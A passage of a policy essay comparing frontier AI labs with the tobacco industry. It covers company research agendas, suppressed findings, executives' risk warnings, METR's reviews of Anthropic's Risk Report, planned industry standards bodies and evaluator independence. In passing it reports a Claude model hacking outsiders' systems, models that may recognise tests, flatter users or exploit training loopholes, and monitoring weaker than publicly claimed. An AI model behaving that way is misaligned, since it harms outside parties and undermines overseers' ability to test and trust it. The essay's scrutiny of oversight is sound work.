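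Casper and his co-authors point out that developers often hold the relevant facts. Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened users after its release in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining which technical and management decisions had caused it. Some harms are also hard to reproduce in a laboratory, and there is no data on disasters that have never happened.

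They compare current demands for proof with a cancer doctor's testimony to Congress in 1965, which opposed action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Surgeon General's committee had published its conclusions on cigarettes the year before, so the doctor was asking for evidence that already existed. People who doubt that AI could cause mass casualties are often disputing a forecast, which makes them more like the honest sceptics of 1950, before the large studies were published.

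Casper and colleagues also criticise a 2024 article by 17 researchers that called for evidence-based AI policy. Five of the 17 had industry positions that the article did not disclose; one was Meta's vice-president of AI research and others had co-founded AI companies. A later note said that "several authors" had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them. The criticism is fair, but the omission doesn't refute the article. The 17 researchers asked for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policy, and Casper and colleagues prefer a fairly modest remedy. They want process rules, which govern how companies develop and document their systems, so that regulators can learn about risks. Hiscott compares such rules to nutrition labels on food rather than bans on ingredients. Someone could accept the 17 researchers' standard for highly committal policy and still support process rules.

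### What company researchers study

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined which dangers the companies' own researchers write about. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. Using an OpenAI model, they classified 1,178 as safety and reliability research and sorted these into eight categories. They split credit for each paper equally among its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

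The companies' influence was strongest in alignment (making models behave as intended) and in testing and evaluation. Universities were far more prominent in research on ethics and bias. Strauss and his co-authors also searched all the titles and abstracts for words about risks in everyday use. The table gives their counts, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
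|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

Relative to their total output, company researchers neglected misinformation, medicine and finance most. They wrote more than their share about accuracy, which includes false statements by chatbots. If fear of lawsuits alone had guided them, they should have avoided accuracy and copyright, since both had already led to legal trouble. But more accurate models are easier to sell, so commercial motives could explain the attention to accuracy as well as the neglect of other topics.

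Universities gave these subjects only a slightly larger share of their papers, about 6% compared with the companies' 4%. Safety and reliability accounted for a larger share of company papers (16%) than of university papers (12%). The counts are rough. To find papers on medicine, for instance, Strauss and his co-authors searched for hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, so they could have missed a paper about patients. They also excluded the system cards in which companies report tests of new models, and these cards sometimes discuss persuasion.

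The pattern is clearer for tobacco companies. Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues (2024) found in *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* that publications with tobacco-industry involvement or funding were mainly about chemistry, toxicology, pharmacology and agriculture, and much less often about health. AI companies, by contrast, publish a good deal on whether their own products behave dangerously, the kind of question the tobacco committee's grants mostly avoided. For example, Anthropic's researchers have written about models that flatter users or exploit loopholes in their training.

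AI-company research still resembles tobacco-funded research in the topics it neglected. The tobacco committee had sponsored no epidemiology by 1960. The nearest equivalent for AI would be research on what happens to people who use chatbots for months, and company researchers published little of it in those years. Strauss and his co-authors found no papers, from companies or universities, on addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them.

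One innocent explanation is cost. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an experiment run entirely on computers can cost under a thousand dollars, while a careful study of people using AI can cost hundreds of thousands. That helps explain why universities haven't filled the gap, but it explains less about the companies, which have more money and already record how people use their products. Anthropic, for example, built Clio, a tool for studying users' conversations while protecting their privacy, although it did not cover business customers. However, *Studying People to Study AI* suggests that the companies have very recently begun to publish more about real users.

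Habit and training are another possible explanation, because the preference for testing models over studying people extends well beyond the companies. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) analysed 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements. Only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Part of that contrast comes from Silva's definitions, which classed papers as ethics if they were mainly about harm to people and groups, and as safety if they were mainly about misuse, misalignment or loss of control of highly capable systems. Labels can also vary with the audience. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's publications, found that those for broad audiences mostly used the term "safety", while academic collaborations were more likely to mention ethics.

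Whether company research is a distraction therefore depends on which harm is at issue. For tobacco there was little doubt about that, because the public wanted to know whether cigarettes caused cancer. People who think the greatest danger is an AI system that escapes human control will see alignment as research on the right question, while people more worried about discrimination, or about teenagers who grow attached to chatbots, will see it as a diversion. Strauss and his co-authors blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy that gives priority to catastrophic risks. If many researchers sincerely hold that philosophy, as seems likely, the companies could get a convenient research agenda simply by hiring them.

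### Disputes over unwelcome findings

Counts of published papers leave out research that companies chose not to publish. Most of what outsiders know about that research comes from leaks and departing staff. In 2020, leaked documents showed that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in some work and to consult policy and public-relations staff on certain topics. That December, Timnit Gebru, a Google researcher, said the company had fired her after she resisted its efforts to suppress her research. Her paper, on the risks of large language models, appeared in 2021.

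A case at Meta is a closer parallel with tobacco, though it involves virtual reality and other apps. Four staff members alleged that the company had hidden research on risks to children, and gave Congress internal documents as support. They said Meta had deleted evidence, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data that might attract regulators. Meta said that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy.

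OpenAI has faced a similar complaint about its economic research. In October 2024 it disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which included an economic research group, and moved the staff to other teams, according to Fortune (2024). In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings, such as evidence on the jobs AI might replace. At least two employees had reportedly left over this, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One was Tom Cunningham, a data scientist who moved to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

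If the report is right, the public would get a selective picture even if every study OpenAI released were accurate. But a press report about an internal dispute is much weaker evidence than R. J. Reynolds's own files. The report also concerns employment, so it is little help in judging how OpenAI treats research on dangerous behaviour by its models.

Companies have other reasons to publish less. Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's public papers between 2023 and 2024, and cite reporting that the company may be holding research back from competitors. Outsiders can't tell whether a missing paper contained a trade secret or an embarrassing result. Medicine partly addresses this problem by having researchers register clinical trials, so others can see when results go unpublished. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that journals require independent ethical approval, and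 perhaps registration, for technology companies' studies of people. That would give outsiders some idea of how many studies the companies start but never publish.

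## Do AI labs' warnings, joint bodies and outside evaluators break the pattern?

The strongest objection to comparing the two industries is that the heads of the leading AI labs warn in public that their product could endanger humanity, whereas cigarette makers denied for decades that theirs caused disease. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that AI companies must talk about the risks, or they could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew of dangers but neither talked about them nor prevented them.

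In September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The tobacco industry offers no real equivalent. George Weissman promised that Philip Morris would stop selling a harmful product, but this was a reassurance rather than a warning.

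### Who gains from the warnings

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI labs use talk of a future catastrophe much as the tobacco industry used its call for more research. In this account, such talk draws attention away from harm that AI already does, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built.

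His evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Musk and other executives called for a pause in developing new language models, but none of them paused. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and seconds later she praised American companies' voluntary rules.

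The sequence fits Kayser-Bril's account but doesn't show intent, and he doubts that the executives agreed on a plan. The warnings also didn't keep the companies from being regulated in Europe, where the AI Act became law in 2024 with extra duties for makers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission's original draft did not include those duties.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, says in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that talk of extinction pushes aside other risks, such as AI systems that armies already use to kill people. The article also points out that the companies want to look like cautious market leaders just as they prepare to sell shares to the public. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years.

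Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers such suspicions by pointing to people with nothing to sell. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Some former employees gave up money to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander also shows that Amodei was debating the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology.

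This is good evidence that the labs didn't invent the danger to sell their products, and that Amodei believes in it. But Shoker's complaint would stand even if every executive were sincere. Clarence Cook Little's doubts about the case against cigarettes helped the tobacco companies whether or not they were sincere. A survey of how much researchers fear catastrophe also doesn't show whether governments neglect other harms as a result.

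The warnings are mostly about AI in general and future models. Companies seem to find it harder to be frank about what their own products have just done. After Anthropic's model Claude hacked outsiders' systems, the company wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from the letter. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI safety, included this in a list of nine complaints about the company, and that Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled it better.

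Amodei replied by listing safety measures that had cost Anthropic commercially, including strict safeguards against the use of its models for biological weapons, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and support for SB 53, a California AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, agrees that the costs were substantial. These measures are better evidence than the speeches, because a company that cared only about its image could have given the speeches and avoided the costs.

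### What METR could see and what it could publish

Anthropic also lets outsiders check some of its claims. METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which sets out the company's case that the risk from its models is low. The report's limitations section includes the possibility that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines whether models might cause a catastrophe by acting on goals their developers never intended. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but more because the models were not yet capable enough than because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic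 had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks. By contrast, the unflattering 1972 assessment of the tobacco council's annual reports was for the industry's private use.

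METR had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May, when it judged that the company's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research (METR, 2026). Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR published both its original review and an updated one.

Anthropic gave METR much more access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks on the assessment. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though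 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. But METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

Anthropic then redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", as METR put it. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

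When R. J. Reynolds withheld Alan Rodgman's findings, outsiders couldn't know what they were missing. METR's readers know that the withheld evidence exists, who withheld it and why, and what people who saw it concluded, but they can't check the reasoning. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since details of how a lab speeds up its research would help its competitors, and Amodei considers a faster race dangerous. But the same explanation could justify withholding almost anything of commercial value, and only METR and Anthropic can judge whether each redaction was necessary.

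METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. That makes the secrecy more harmful, because more people need to examine ambiguous evidence than clear evidence. Cotra (2026) makes a similar point about the whole field in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. An accountant can audit a company's books privately because accountants agree on how to do it. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and Cotra thinks they can't develop one if they have to rely on judgments whose basis they can't see.

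METR's access also revealed a small gap between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

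The wording mattered because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

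Calling 1.97 "not yet" two is much less misleading than telling smokers that nobody has proved anything. METR, an outside evaluator, caught it within three months, but only because Anthropic had shown it the private version.

After vetoing California's AI safety bill, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their California Report on Frontier AI Policy (June 2025) cites tobacco as an industry whose private knowledge could have helped the public and policymakers much earlier. It recommends that AI developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders verify the claims, and that the law protect whistleblowers and independent researchers. METR's work at Anthropic supplies some of that verification, but only because the company agreed to it.

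### The labs' joint bodies

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on safety and industry standards. That October it announced an AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million from the four companies and several philanthropic donors.

The fund does better than the tobacco industry's TIRC on the choice of topics. Its main purpose was to pay outside researchers to develop tests for dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models, so it addressed the product itself. The arrangements for funding and appointments are less reassuring. An independent organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first, with advice from a committee that included experts from AI companies. Meridian closed in 2025, and the Forum, which the labs founded, has since managed the grants for research on the labs' products. The grants also do little to give outsiders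 more information, because a researcher with money to test a released model still doesn't get the lab's internal results.

The Frontier Model Forum also publishes guidance on how outsiders should assess its members. It distinguishes "confirmatory" assessments, which check whether a developer's own assessment was sound, from "robustness" assessments, in which outsiders apply their own methods. METR's reviews of the Risk Report are close to the confirmatory kind. They can expose a bad argument, but the developer has already chosen which risks the report covers.

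Under a proposal in Tech Policy Press, the labs would pool money in a common fund for independent assessments, and the Forum would provide the first instalment. The proposal's rationale is that charitable money is too small and unpredictable to support the work. No lab would directly pay its own assessor, but assessors would still depend on the industry as a whole, and the cigarette makers also pooled their money.

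Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning a more ambitious body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Li Jia's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese account of the same reporting, says the body would likely support outside tests of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, define how labs should carry out their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors.

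The model is FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Hassabis, who proposed the idea in July, argued that testing the most powerful systems would take scarce experts and a lot of computing power, so most of the money would probably have to come from industry. FINRA shows that this can work, since its members fund it and it still fines brokers and expels them from the business. But most American brokers who deal with the public have to join, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it and approves its rules. The labs had not settled who would join their authority, and Stan found no account of its enforcement powers.

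The three labs apparently first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Li reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had opposed it, and that the White House then told the labs to agree on standards among themselves first. This account comes from anonymous sources, but if it is right, then unlike Britain's voluntary tobacco agreements, the plan did not begin as a way to head off binding rules. A voluntary authority might still make a law look less urgent, even if its founders don't want that.

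The labs' working group has discussed well-known candidates, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Famous appointees are weak evidence that the new body would differ from the TIRC, which also hired a nationally known scientist. The reported topics are directly about the product, which counts in the plan's favour. Nobody has reported who would decide what the authority publishes, who would speak for it, or how much of the labs' private evidence it would see. The working group had not decided whether it should test models itself, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does in part.

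Accreditation raises a problem that the TIRC never did, because the labs would found, and probably fund, the organisation that decides who may audit them. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, was among the possible scientific advisers, although the working group had not yet approached everyone on its list. If she accepted, she would be advising the body that accredits evaluators while running an evaluator herself.

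Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere competes with those labs, so he has an interest in saying so, but some people in the industry told The Information that the authority could make it harder for developers of open-source models to take part in setting standards.

### How independent the evaluators are

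*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper from January 2026, helps to explain why evaluators want to work inside the labs. According to the paper, even the best outside assessments lacked features that are normal in established industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on private information. Anthropic announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but said the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that Altman had pledged.

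The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on the conditions for such embedded evaluators, including that labs should rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the Forum's own members qualify. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, many of them linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Those charities fund the evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators.

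One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs a member organisation called Guidelight and has worked for OpenAI, for a charity in this network and for a university centre that it funds. Alexander's essay uses Hedley as evidence for the other side. Amodei brought him to OpenAI in 2017, where he proposed a coalition of labs to avoid a dangerous race. By his account, OpenAI's president kept asking how the company would raise more money. His career can show both a long-standing concern about safety and close ties to the people he may have to judge.

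Bak-Coleman's map shows connections but doesn't show that they biased any findings, and METR's criticism of Anthropic is hard to reconcile with simple capture. Shared donors could still have a subtler effect. Investors with stakes in AI companies might prefer lenient evaluators, while charities worried about extinction might prefer evaluators who share that worry and pay less attention to harms such as discrimination. Bak-Coleman also argues that an evaluator's independence depends partly on whether a reasonable outsider would trust it, a test he takes from METR's own policy. Under that policy, staff should imagine publishing their conflicts of interest in full and consider whether an unaffiliated person would then have "materially less trust in the assessment".

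METR has stricter rules on money than the TIRC's scientific advisers, who could receive the committee's grants. Elizabeth Barnes has written that METR has not accepted payment from the leading labs for running evaluations. It is funded by donations and, according to its page on a fundraising site, cannot accept any from employees of those labs or at their direction. The rule as stated there does not mention investors, the group that most concerns Bak-Coleman. METR does accept free model access and free tokens, the units companies use to charge for their models. For the autumn assessment, Anthropic supplied tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

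METR also has ties to the labs besides money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from judging Anthropic. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but readers still have to decide how far to discount its more favourable conclusions, such as its agreement that the current risk is low.

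Stricter rules on independence would not give an evaluator any power over the lab. Apollo Research, one of the assessors OpenAI chose, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions about building new models. Amodei compared the embedded evaluators he proposed to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but bank supervisors have the legal authority to order changes. METR can publish its criticism, but Anthropic can redact the evidence and, as Gyges points out, can end METR's access at any time.
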